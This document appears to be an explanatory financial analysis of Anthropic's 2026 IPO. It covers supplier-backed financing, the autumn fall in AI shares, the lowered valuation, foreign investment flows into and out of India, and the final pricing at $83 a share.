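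Borrowed money funds other orders. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged roughly $36 billion of debt for a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company repays its lenders from Anthropic's rent. Broadcom, which helps produce the chips, guarantees about $29 billion of the debt, according to capefearadvisors. Broadcom gets its sales now, but it would have to compensate the lenders if Anthropic stopped paying rent and nobody else wanted the chips.

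Anthropic's finances are good evidence against the charge of circularity, at least for purchases it has already made. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. If suppliers' investments had been paying for its computing, Anthropic would have spent much of the money it raised. Customers paid for most of the computing instead. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also told investors that customers were "gobbling" up new capacity as fast as Amazon could install it.

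The reply is weaker for future years, when the annual payments exceed Anthropic's current revenue, and it does not apply to every developer Nvidia has backed. Suppliers may also run short of money. Anthropic warned that some of them need outside finance to buy chips and build data centers, so if lenders became less willing to lend, capacity could arrive late or not at all, even while customers wanted more.

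### The week to 6 November

Investors had talked of a valuation for Anthropic near $2 trillion in October, and then of about $1.5 trillion. In early November, three prospective institutional investors told The Wall Street Journal that $1.5 trillion was probably still too high, and one prospective investor thought $1 trillion possible, according to Duprey. He argued that the reaction appeared in the shares of Anthropic's partners because Anthropic had no public shares yet.

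As a rough check, suppose investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion during the week. An owner of 10% to 21% of the company would have lost $50 billion to $105 billion, which is 2% to 4% of Amazon's market value. The calculation for Nvidia assumes that it had already invested the full $50 billion and that all its stakes in AI developers lost a third of their value.

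| Company | Change implied by the stake alone | Actual change, week to 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Fall of 2% to 4% | Rise of 7.9% |
| Microsoft | Fall of less than 0.1% | Rise of 1.7% |
| Nvidia | Fall of about 0.3% | Fall of 8.8% |

Amazon had the largest known stake of the three and a big contract with Anthropic, yet its shares rose most. About three-quarters of the week's gain only reversed the fall around its results, returning the shares to their 28 October price. They had dropped 4.25% to $243.79 on 29 October, before the results came out, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊2026年Q3财报* (2026). They closed the next day at about $240 and reached about $259 on 6 November.

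The biggest known part of the rise came on Monday 2 November, when Amazon's shares were up 4.4% during trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *亚马逊股价上涨4.4%，报250.795美元/股，总市值报2.71万亿美元* (2026). Oil fell 7% that day and US bond yields also dropped. Cheaper fuel lowers Amazon's delivery costs, and lower yields help it borrow to build data centers. Investors may also have reconsidered Amazon's results, which showed AWS growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Any loss on Anthropic was too small to outweigh these factors, though Amazon might have risen further without it.

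Microsoft's rise of 1.7% is ordinary for a week. It is still slight evidence against the order channel, because Microsoft also sells computing power to Anthropic, and doubts about whether Anthropic could pay should have hurt Microsoft's share price.

Nvidia's shares fell, as Duprey's argument requires, but by much more than the argument can explain. The 8.8% fall took around $440 billion off the value of a company worth about $5 trillion. That is almost as much as Anthropic had committed to spend with all its suppliers by the end of 2030, and Nvidia would receive only part of that money, of which only part would be profit. Investors must have been worried about AI spending in general. On Thursday 5 November alone, companies listed on the Nasdaq lost about $2.5 trillion in value in a broad fall in technology shares.

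Technology shares had also fallen before the investor suggested $1 trillion, so lower share prices seem to have reduced Anthropic's expected value rather than the other way round. Anthropic's own news that week was mixed for suppliers, since the amended filing showed larger orders as well as an operating loss.

Alphabet's shares fell sharply on 29 October, just after the company reported slower growth than analysts expected and a further drain on its cash. Anthropic had published its prospectus three days earlier, but Alphabet's results are enough to explain the fall.

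FinancialContent's *Why Amazon (AMZN) stock is up today* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares were down 5.1% during trading on the following Monday, 9 November, while those of its competitor AMD were up 11.7% and Amazon's were up another 3.6%. The problem was specific to Nvidia, since AMD should have fallen too if investors had been worried mainly about orders from AI developers.

Nvidia's shares later dropped as much as 10% on reports that the board was preparing to oust its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia board weighs Huang's future as shares tumble* (2026). Huang left on 11 November, and Kress became interim chief executive the next day. Nvidia's shares fell 12.75% over the five trading days to 13 November, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq rose, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise*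 (2026). The change of leadership cannot explain the whole decline, because the shares had already fallen 21.4% in the month to 6 November. But it makes the share price after he left almost useless as evidence about Anthropic.

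## October to mid-November 2026: the prospectus, the fall in AI shares and the lower price

Investors learned about Anthropic's finances in stages. On 28 September Reuters published 2025 figures from a leaked draft of the prospectus. By 14 October the press had reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion (Wheatley 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). The public prospectus followed on 26 October with accounts to the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter.

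AI shares fell steeply during the same weeks, and the valuation investors expected for Anthropic fell by about a third. Either fall could have caused the other, or news largely unrelated to the sale could have caused both.

### Revenue, losses and customers

In the amendment, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the three months to September, about twelve times the figure for a year earlier. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, down from 144% growth in the second quarter. The increase was also smaller in dollars, at $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

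Anthropic had warned in the October filing that growth would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). Price cuts on new models and discounts for large customers reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Without these cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown about 52%, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown.

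In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) wrote that the biggest open question about the company's finances was why its growth had slowed. Anthropic may have been short of computing power, since it was paying a premium for extra capacity at short notice. If so, its long-term computing contracts should help. If customer demand was weakening instead, the same contracts would leave it paying for machines it could not fully use.

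Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter. It blamed the $5 billion of short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. With those charges, it would still have broken even if the $5 billion of computing had cost about 11% less under long-term contracts. Excluding donations and share-based pay, operating profit rose slightly, but the operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

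The net loss of $23.29 billion was far larger, but about 98% of it arose outside operations. About $21.9 billion came from non-cash revaluations of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Such revaluations made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

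Anthropic's dependence on a few customers was a more serious concern. According to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), the leaked draft showed that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025. Some investors guessed these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that also offer competitors' models.

By 2026 revenue was less concentrated. Sacra reports that no customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months and that the five largest provided about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter. Over the nine months, those five customers still provided about $8.3 billion, well above Anthropic's entire revenue for 2025. Contracted revenue still to be earned had risen to $13.8 billion by the end of September, which is less than one quarter's sales. Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms had supplied 5% to 7% of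 nine-month revenue, so enforcing its rules could reduce sales.

### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, set a record on 6 October, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). On 22 October it fell 2.58%, its steepest one-day drop since June. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) linked this to companies' results and their heavy spending on AI.

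Losses were larger the following week. Alphabet fell 13% on 29 October, its worst day on record, after growth in search advertising slowed (Lang and Uberti, 2026, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). Answers written by Google's own AI contributed to the slowdown. Intel fell 29% on 30 October after forecasting a long slowdown in PC sales, and the Nasdaq Composite ended its worst month in more than a year. Chip companies lost $1 trillion in market value in one day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap*. The AI boom had contributed to Intel's problem by driving up the price of the memory chips that PCs need, but Anthropic's accounts had no obvious connection to it.

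On Thursday 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.52%, its biggest drop in 19 months, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Nvidia lost 9.26%, while AMD and the memory maker Micron each lost more than 17%. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The main index of American chip shares fell as much as 11.2% during the day, to its lowest level in more than six months.

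The immediate trigger for the fall in AI shares was the midterm elections on 3 November. Voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit the building of data centers, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. The broad market rose the next day, but shares tied to data centers began to fall, with the cloud company CoreWeave losing roughly 10%. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States would be cancelled. The bank UBS thought construction pauses could put about 30% of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

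Those forecasts would justify a sizeable fall in chip shares, but perhaps a smaller one than on 5 November, because a delayed data center still needs chips eventually. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, also said that all the large cloud companies were considering building outside the United States, where they would need the same equipment.

Investors were already worried about financing. US interest rates rose late in the summer, which made borrowing harder for CoreWeave, Nebius and other small cloud companies that build data centers with debt. By 5 November, CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half of their market value since the October peak. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

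The third common explanation was doubt about returns. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), summarising a BBC report, describes investors as increasingly unsure that the spending would pay off. Ted Parkhill, a fund manager, told Reuters that the market was "moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI". Reuters did not list Anthropic's coming share sale among the causes of the fall.

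### From $2 trillion to a range of $70 to $78

Doubts that Anthropic could reach a $2 trillion valuation had started before AI shares fell. On 2 October, four days before the Nasdaq's record, *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026) described these doubts and questions about the company's growth. Anthropic had already moved its listing from October to November. SB Energy, which builds AI data centers, and the health-tracker maker Oura had also delayed their listings, and Oura blamed market conditions.

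According to Duprey, the amount Anthropic was expected to raise fell from as much as $100 billion to around $80 billion as its expected valuation fell from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, with one prospective investor suggesting $1 trillion.

The highest valuation came in August from six backers who already held shares, while the lowest, $1 trillion, came from an investor who was considering buying and stood to gain from a low price. Part of the apparent halving may therefore reflect whom reporters asked. Neither figure was an offer to trade.

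By 11 November Anthropic was marketing the shares at $70 to $78. With about 18 billion shares on a fully diluted basis, that range implied a valuation of $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a sale of 825 million shares, about 24 million of them from existing holders. The public offering would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion. *‘Cleared for Takeoff’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that another $26 billion was to come from a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

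Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* that orders at this price were several times the number of shares on offer by 11 November and close to seven times by Sunday 15 November. Seven times the offering would be about $430 billion at the middle of the range. Investors may not have had that much money ready, because funds that expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more than they want. Still, so many orders suggest that the underwriters had chosen a cautious range, and Anthropic (2026) set the final price above it, at $83.

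### Did the sale push AI shares down?

The order of events rules out some explanations and weakens others.

| Date | News about Anthropic's sale | AI and technology shares |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September to 1 October | Leaked draft; listing moves to November | Nasdaq Composite sets a record on 6 October |
| 14 October | Reports of slower third-quarter growth | No sharp fall until 22 October |
| 26 October | Public prospectus | Brief improvement in mood |
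| 29 and 30 October | None | Alphabet down 13%, then Intel down 29% |
| 2 November | Third-quarter operating loss | Amazon up 4.4% during trading |
| 5 November | None | Nasdaq Composite down 5.52% |
| By 11 November | Range of $70 to $78; heavy orders | AI shares rising, except Nvidia |
| 15 to 18 November | Orders near seven times the offering; price set above the range | AI shares falling again |

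One argument for blaming the sale for the fall in AI shares rests on the timing of the October peak. By 1 October investors knew that Anthropic was aiming to list before Thanksgiving, in late November, and that the sale might be the largest ever. Funds that wanted the shares had about seven weeks to raise cash. It would have made sense for them to sell shares in chip makers and other AI companies, which Anthropic could replace in their portfolios, before other funds did. The Nasdaq peaked on 6 October, and chip shares were among those that fell most. Paul Kedrosky had predicted this kind of selling after SpaceX's listing.

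However, the losses on 5 November do not look like the result of funds selling shares to raise cash. A fund that needs billions of dollars quickly would sell heavily traded shares, such as Amazon and Alphabet. Those two were down only 2.5% and 2% when Reuters reported that day. Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, much smaller companies that run data centers, were each down more than 14%. Selling their shares could not have raised much of the cash for Anthropic's sale, but the companies had a great deal to lose from limits on construction.

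Even for the final, larger sale, Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier implies a $535 billion fall in the value of US shares, only about a fifth of what companies listed on the Nasdaq lost on 5 November. The seven companies in the private placement were also likely to pay from their own cash rather than by selling shares.

Funds may still have had a modest effect on prices by selling AI shares to pay for the new ones. AI shares fell again in the week of the pricing, when funds were about to need the money, and some of the selling in October may also have been to raise cash. Measuring the effect would require funds' trading records, because the offering coincided with much bigger news.

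Anthropic's disclosures could have hurt AI shares even if no investors sold them to raise cash, because slower revenue growth cast doubt on the company's future orders for computing power. This explanation fits the reports of 14 October reasonably well, since they came eight days before the first sharp fall. It could also apply to the operating loss announced on 2 November, three days before the crash.

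The disclosures may have added to doubts about AI spending, but there is little sign that they started the fall. The leaked draft had already shown $518 billion of computing commitments and an operating loss of about $8 billion for 2025, and the Nasdaq later set a record. According to Lang and Uberti, the full prospectus briefly cheered investors when it came out on 26 October because revenue was growing quickly. By 2 November investors had known the approximate third-quarter revenue for more than two weeks. The operating loss was newer, but the biggest falls came after company results and an election.

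### Did falling shares lower Anthropic's price?

There is better evidence that the fall in AI shares lowered Anthropic's price. Underwriters and investors value a new company partly by comparing it with similar ones, whose shares were falling. The investor who suggested $1 trillion did so after the sell-off, and Anthropic began marketing its price range within a week of the 5 November crash. Investors who had just lost money on chip shares had good reason to demand a lower price for another AI company.

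The fall in the market does not explain all of the reduction. By mid-November the Nasdaq 100 was 13% below its October peak, while the top of Anthropic's range was 30% below $2 trillion. AI shares usually move more than the index, and some had fallen much further, but doubts about the $2 trillion figure had begun before the peak. Anthropic's slower growth was a separate reason to pay less.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of lower-than-expected revenue from that of the fall in the Nasdaq 100. Over the summer, investors expected Anthropic's annualised revenue to reach $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year. Sacra estimates that it rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. At that pace it would reach about $92 billion by the end of December, 16% below the middle of the forecast. Cutting the $2 trillion valuation by 16% gives $1.67 trillion,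 and a further 13% cut for the fall in the Nasdaq 100 gives $1.45 trillion, slightly above the top of the valuation range.

On these figures, slower growth and lower share prices contributed about equally to the lower price. The calculation probably understates both effects, because slower growth usually lowers the multiple of revenue that investors will pay, and AI shares fell further than the index. But $2 trillion was a seller's figure, which buyers would probably have bargained down anyway.

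Higher interest rates may have lowered both Anthropic's price and other AI shares. They raise borrowing costs for companies that build data centers and make distant profits worth less today. If investors require a return of 11% a year instead of 10%, a profit expected in ten years is worth about 9% less today. Much of Anthropic's valuation depended on profits at least that far away. The election results could also have affected both, since Anthropic needs new data centers to grow and chip makers rely on sales to them.

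Common causes best explain the fall in AI shares, but Anthropic's price did not simply follow the market. On 18 November Dina described AI shares as sliding, with the Nasdaq 100 still well below its peak. Anthropic nevertheless sold its shares at $5 above the top of its range, and sold 155 million more than planned.

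## Foreign money leaves India and returns, January to November 2026

Foreign portfolio investors withdrew about $31 billion from Indian shares between January and October 2026. They put about half back in November, while Anthropic was taking orders for its IPO and American AI shares were falling. Officials and analysts had blamed much of the earlier selling on the appeal of AI shares abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI were the largest upcoming AI investments, so some funds may have sold Indian shares to pay for them.

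### How India counts foreign money

Indian reports count money in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). A lakh crore is a trillion rupees, worth about $10.6 billion in November.

Foreign investors keep their Indian securities with custodian banks, which report the trades. NSDL, one of the two depositories that keep India's electronic records of share ownership, totals these reports up to the previous trading day in *FPI / FII Investment Details (Calendar Year)* (2020). The stock exchanges publish a quicker, provisional count of foreigners' trades in listed shares, but it leaves out shares they buy in IPOs and other new issues.

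The depository's count, which includes new issues, can show net buying by foreigners when a count of listed shares alone shows net selling. In the week to 13 February, foreigners bought 24.0 billion rupees of new issues and sold a net 4.6 billion rupees of listed shares, according to India Infoline (2026). The depository recorded a net purchase of 19.4 billion rupees.

The gap grows very large over longer periods. IANS's *FIIs pump record Rs 1.01 lakh crore into Indian equities in November* (2026) reported that foreigners had sold for 16 straight months to October and withdrawn ₹6.32 lakh crore. NSDL's data for the same months show four months of net buying and a total outflow of ₹3.84 lakh crore. New issues probably explain most of the difference.

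Totals also depend on whether they include bonds. In June, foreigners put a record ₹53,363 crore into Indian debt, slightly more than they took out of shares, according to Kotak Neo's *FPIs Pump In Record ₹53,300 Crore In Debt* (2026). India therefore had a small net inflow that month despite heavy selling of shares.

By 1 December, foreigners had become net buyers for India's fiscal year, which begins in April, with net purchases of ₹2,611 crore, according to Free Press Journal's *Foreign Investors Turn Net Buyers In FY27, Record November Inflows Drive Reversal* (2026). They were still net sellers of about ₹1.29 lakh crore for the calendar year.

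The table below covers shares only, including new issues. The January to June figures are from the depository NSDL, as published in the Reserve Bank of India's *Net Investment by FPIs in the Indian Capital Market* (2026). The July to October figures are from the other depository, CDSL, as reported in Business Standard's *FPIs pull out ₹34,843 cr from equities in Oct* (2026). Outlook Business' *FPIs have infused ₹23,544 crore so far in August* (2026) shows that the two depositories' figures match for February to June, so the series can be joined. The November figure is worked back from NSDL's total for the fiscal year.

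| Month of 2026 | Net purchases, ₹ crore | Total since January | Total since April |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −35,962 | −35,962 | |
| February | +22,615 | −13,347 | |
| March | −117,775 | −131,122 | |
| April | −60,847 | −191,969 | −60,847 |
| May | −32,963 | −224,932 | −93,810 |
| June | −49,340 | −274,272 | −143,150 |
| July | +20,200 | −254,072 | −122,950 |
| August | +29,631 | −224,441 | −93,319 |
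| September | −35,861 | −260,302 | −129,180 |
| October | −34,843 | −295,145 | −164,023 |
| November | +156,488 | −138,657 | −7,535 |

### The selling

About three-quarters of foreigners' net selling from January to October came before Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June. March, when war in Iran was unsettling Indian shares and oil prices were high, accounted for 40% of the net selling. Foreigners were also net sellers in 2025, by $18.9 billion.

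By 6 June the year's outflow had reached nearly ₹2.84 lakh crore, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Trade Slowdown May Bring Foreign Money Back To India* (2026). The monthly figures add up to only ₹2.68 lakh crore, consisting of ₹2.25 lakh crore that foreigners had withdrawn by the end of May and the ₹42,926 crore that the newspaper gives for the first days of June.

Foreign investors bought Indian shares in July and August, then withdrew $3.8 billion in September, according to Business Today's *FIIs dump $3.8 billion in Indian stocks* (2026). IANS's *FPIs are selling but Indian equities not under foreign-investor stress* (2026) reported 15 straight sessions of selling from 24 September, totalling about ₹84,000 crore of listed shares by the exchanges' provisional count. By mid-October the year's outflow exceeded $33 billion.

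Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister, discussed the outflow on 16 October at the International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings in Bangkok. She pointed to a shift of global money towards AI opportunities in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, according to *Sitharaman flags $33 billion FPI outflows* (Trivedi, 2026). India has few listed companies that gain directly from AI spending. Sitharaman added that plentiful liquidity was making it easy for investors to leave. That liquidity would also make India a convenient place for a global fund to raise cash.

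The flow data do not strongly support the idea that money leaving India went to Taiwan and South Korea. From January to mid-December 2025, foreigners withdrew almost $18 billion from India and about $4 billion from each of the other two markets, according to MNI (2025). In October 2026 they withdrew nearly $45 billion from Taiwan and South Korea combined. These figures do not cover the United States, so some of the money leaving India may still have gone there.

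### The return

Foreigners bought ₹1,166 crore of listed shares on the day Sitharaman spoke, which ended the selling streak. The depositories' figure for October's outflow then fell from about ₹52,100 crore to ₹48,056 crore on 23 October (EconoTimes, *FPIs Net Sell ₹48,056 Crore in Indian Equities Through Oct. 23*, 2026) and to ₹34,843 crore by the end of the month.

Far more foreign money came back after the American midterm elections on 3 November. Foreigners bought a net ₹45,970 crore in the first week of the month, according to IANS's *Global AI sell-off makes India attractive for foreign portfolio investors* (2026). By 20 November, their net purchases for the month had easily passed the previous monthly record of ₹70,896 crore, set in November 2020.

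The brokerage Axis Capital counted about $16 billion of purchases from 16 October to around 23 November, according to Moneycontrol Hindi (2026). India's weight in MSCI's emerging-markets index rose by a reported 4% over the same period, to 14.7%. Its starting weight was about 14.1% if the 4% is a relative increase, or 10.7% if it means percentage points.

The higher weight results mostly from the rally, because MSCI's weights follow the market value of the shares that foreigners can buy. When Indian shares rise and Korean shares fall, India's weight goes up even if nobody moves any money. A fund that copies the index already holds the shares and does not need to buy more. But an active fund that had kept India well below its index weight falls further behind the index when India rallies.

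### What each explanation predicts

Analysts gave several reasons for the flows, most of which could apply at the same time. The reasons have different implications for the timing of the flows and for other countries.

| Explanation | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for US share sales | Selling builds up until investors pay for the new shares, then stops | Heavy selling in the first week of June, heavy buying in November |
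| The AI trade | Money leaves India when AI shares rise and returns when they fall | Fits most of the months from July to November |
| Oil | Money leaves oil importers when oil is expensive | Fits India in March and November, but not Korea or Taiwan |
| The rupee | Foreigners sell when they expect the rupee to weaken | Heavy selling in early June although the rupee had recovered |
| Share valuations | Foreigners sell expensive shares and buy cheap ones | Selling near the October low, buying after prices had risen |
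| Tax | Flows change when tax rules change | Record bond purchases in June, when India eased tax on some of them |

SpaceX's IPO is the best evidence for the cash explanation. Foreigners withdrew about $4.5 billion from Indian shares in the first six days of June, 87% of the month's total. SpaceX was then marketing its shares, and investors had to pay for them by 15 June. Selling almost stopped for the rest of the month, which is consistent with funds having raised the cash they needed. The Nasdaq had just fallen by about 5%, so if the AI trade had been driving the flows, foreigners should have been buying Indian shares. But one week is weak evidence, and geopolitical and trade worries were also hurting Indian shares.

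The AI trade explains the flows better from July onwards. In early June, VK Vijayakumar, chief investment strategist at the Indian firm Geojit Investments, said that money could return to India if enthusiasm for AI shares cooled. Foreigners then bought in July and August, which he attributed to volatility in South Korea and a withdrawal from the "chip trade". They sold again in September and early October as the Nasdaq climbed to its record, and bought heavily in November after AI shares had fallen. Vijayakumar's explanation is more persuasive than most because he gave it before the money returned.

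Oil prices began to fall at almost the same time. Brent crude reached $110 a barrel on 16 October and had fallen nearly 16% by 23 November, according to Free Press Journal's *India Draws Foreign Flows, AI Sell-Off Spurs Market Rotation* (2026). India imports most of its oil, so a lower price supports the rupee and reduces many companies' costs. But South Korea and Taiwan also depend on imported oil, and foreign money left both. By mid-November, about $10 billion had entered India, while $9.3 billion had left South Korea and nearly $21 billion had left Taiwan, according to the brokerage PL Capital in Free Press Journal's *Foreign Investors Pour In ₹1.29 Lakh Crore* (2026). The South Korean and Taiwanese markets have many chip companies, so AI is the likelier reason for the difference.

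American interest rates could affect all three countries. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, which made American bonds more attractive than shares in emerging markets. It left the rate unchanged in late October, and long-term bond yields fell. That may have helped India in November, but it should have helped South Korea and Taiwan too.

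A weaker rupee reduces a foreign investor's return in dollars. If an Indian share price stays the same while the exchange rate goes from 90 to 95 rupees per dollar, the investor loses about 5% in dollars. Foreigners who expect such a fall have a reason to sell early. But their sales also weaken the rupee, and their purchases strengthen it. The rupee reached an eight-month high in November, and PL Capital attributed the rise partly to the inflows, so the currency may have amplified the swing in foreign money without starting it.

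Valuations poorly explain when foreigners sold and when they returned. In October, Free Press Journal's *FPI Outflows Hit Record ₹3 Lakh Crore In 2026* (2026) listed expensive shares among the reasons for foreign selling. In late November, PL Capital described the Nifty, the main index of large Indian companies, as trading at 17 times expected earnings, below its long-term average of about 21. The index had by then risen about 17% from its October low, so on the same earnings forecasts, foreigners had been selling at around 14.5 times earnings. News about profits explains the timing better. Nifty companies reported that earnings had grown 27% in the September quarter, the fastest growth in 17 quarters.

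India taxes foreign investors' gains on shares, which may lead them to hold fewer. But such rules seldom change within weeks, so tax is unlikely to explain a sudden reversal. Tax may have mattered for bonds, however. Around the start of June, the government exempted certain investments in government securities from tax and gave foreigners wider access to them. Most of June's record debt purchases went into instruments linked to those securities.

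### Anthropic's pricing date as a test

Foreign investors were buying in India as the pricing of Anthropic's shares on 18 November approached, and they kept buying in the week of the pricing. If they had sold their Indian holdings mainly to pay for Anthropic's shares, their selling should have grown as the date approached. In the table, the figure for 9 to 14 November is the $3.7 billion from The New Indian Express' *Foreign investors pump $8.9 bn into D-Street in November* (2026), converted into rupees. The figures for later weeks come from IANS's *FII inflows in Indian markets reach Rs 1,29,579 crore in November* (2026).

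| Week in November | Net foreign purchases, ₹ crore | Average per session, ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 45,970 | 9,200 |
| 9 to 14 | about 34,700 | 8,700 |
| 16 to 20, Anthropic's pricing | 32,647 | 6,529 |
| 23 to 27 | 17,630 | 4,407 |

The cash explanation could still hold if funds had raised the money earlier. In September investors expected a sale of up to $100 billion in October, so a careful fund would have been preparing for it during the 15-session selling streak from 24 September to 15 October. Once the sale turned out to be later and smaller than expected, funds with more cash than they needed could have put some of it back into India.

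This reply fits the dates quite well, but it cannot explain the amounts. Foreigners sold almost $9 billion of listed shares during the streak and bought about $16 billion of Indian shares from 16 October. Even if they had raised the whole $9 billion for Anthropic and then returned it all to India, about $7 billion of the purchases would need another explanation.

The choice of shares also counts against the reply. In the first half of October, foreigners withdrew ₹47,955 crore from India but bought ₹2,599 crore of IT shares, more than in any other sector, according to Business Standard's *Amid ₹48,000 crore FPI retreat, technology stocks are lone bright spot* (2026). Shares in large IT companies are among the easiest to sell in India, so funds short of cash had little reason to buy more of them.

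Foreigners might also have bought even more without Anthropic's sale. Their average daily purchases fell by about a quarter in the week of the pricing. But purchases fell by another third the following week, when investors no longer needed cash for the sale and should have bought more. National totals also combine thousands of funds, so some could have sold Indian shares to buy Anthropic while others bought more than enough to offset those sales.

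South Korea and Taiwan are more plausible sources of cash for Anthropic than India. Their chip shares are closer substitutes for an AI developer than Indian bank shares are, and close substitutes lost the most value in Braun and Larrain's study. The $45 billion that left the two markets in October was also large enough to be a significant source. But worries about AI spending and American limits on chip exports gave investors good reasons to sell those shares anyway.

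### Buying new shares while selling old ones

Foreign investors kept buying new Indian shares while they sold listed ones. By 19 September 2026 they had put ₹48,550 crore into new issues that year, according to IANS's *FPI selling reaches Rs 23,676 crore this month amid high crude prices* (2026). That means they sold about ₹2.70 lakh crore of listed shares from January to August, a fifth more than the net outflow in the monthly series. Over two years they invested $22 billion in new issues and withdrew $50 billion from listed shares, according to the brokerage Motilal Oswal, quoted in Business Today's *FIIs invest $22 billion in IPOs, dump $50 billion in listed stocks* (2026).

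Funds buy in IPOs partly for practical reasons. Buying $100 million of a company's shares on the exchange would push up the price, but in an IPO a fund can get a large block at one price. India also lets big institutions, known as anchor investors, take an allotment before the offer opens to the public. Many of the new companies are in businesses with few listed alternatives. A fund can therefore sell bank shares it has held for ten years and buy shares in a newly listed company without changing its opinion of India.

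Some foreigners probably sold listed Indian shares to pay for new Indian shares, just as others may have sold them to pay for SpaceX. Purchases of new issues could account for at most about a sixth of the listed shares that foreigners sold between January and August, or around $5 billion. That is slightly more than foreigners withdrew in the week before SpaceX's sale.

### How domestic funds cushioned prices

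Domestic mutual funds, insurers and other institutions bought ₹6.83 lakh crore of Indian shares between January and 12 October, more than twice the ₹3.08 lakh crore that foreigners withdrew. Much of this money came from households. Many Indians pay into mutual funds through systematic investment plans, which take a fixed sum from a saver's bank account every month. These plans were bringing in more than ₹32,000 crore a month by the autumn, nearly as much as foreigners withdrew in September.

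Regular contributions give fund managers new money to invest whether share prices are rising or falling. In July domestic institutions were buyers for the 36th month in a row, according to Outlook Money (2026). In the week to 16 October foreigners sold about ₹8,990 crore, yet the Nifty rose 2.8%.

Benchmark indexes had nevertheless lost nearly 12% since the start of the year. Domestic institutions bought more than twice as much as foreign investors withdrew, so the rest of the shares they bought must have come from new issues and other sellers, such as companies' founders and early backers. Expensive oil and worries about profits could lower prices despite this buying. Prices would probably have fallen further without it, but the foreign outflow alone is a poor guide to how far Indian shares should have fallen.

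Domestic institutions became sellers in November. By the 27th they had sold ₹55,454 crore, about 43% of what foreigners bought by the exchanges' count. The Nifty rose 8.6% in the first week of the month alone, though this selling should have restrained the rally.

Foreign money cannot have produced most of that rise directly. The ₹45,970 crore that foreigners bought was about 0.1% of an Indian stock market worth roughly $5 trillion. With Gabaix and Koijen's US multiplier of 5, those purchases would raise prices by about 0.5%. Short sellers also had to buy shares back, which added to the gains. Good news on profits and oil probably did more, by raising the price all investors would pay.

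## 18 November to early December 2026: Anthropic's first weeks of trading

On the evening of 18 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The underwriters then exercised their full option on another 147 million shares. According to Anthropic, this brought the public offering to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion when the sale closed two days later. That was more than the $86.2 billion SpaceX had raised, including its own underwriters' extra shares.

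About $91.6 billion of the money went to the company, before fees. The other $2 billion went to its seven co-founders, whom Dina identifies as the selling shareholders. A private placement of 313 million shares at the same price raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to $119.5 billion.

### Suppliers among the buyers

The buyers in the private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips, help design them or rent out computing power, so they earn more when Anthropic spends more on computing.

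Critics of circular financing object that the suppliers will get some of their money back as revenue. The $26 billion is more than a third of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic had to pay for computing over the next year.

A supplier may also be willing to overpay. Suppose a chip maker pays $1 billion for shares worth $800 million, and the investment helps it win orders that bring in $500 million of profit. The chip maker comes out $300 million ahead, so its purchase is poor evidence that the shares were worth $1 billion.

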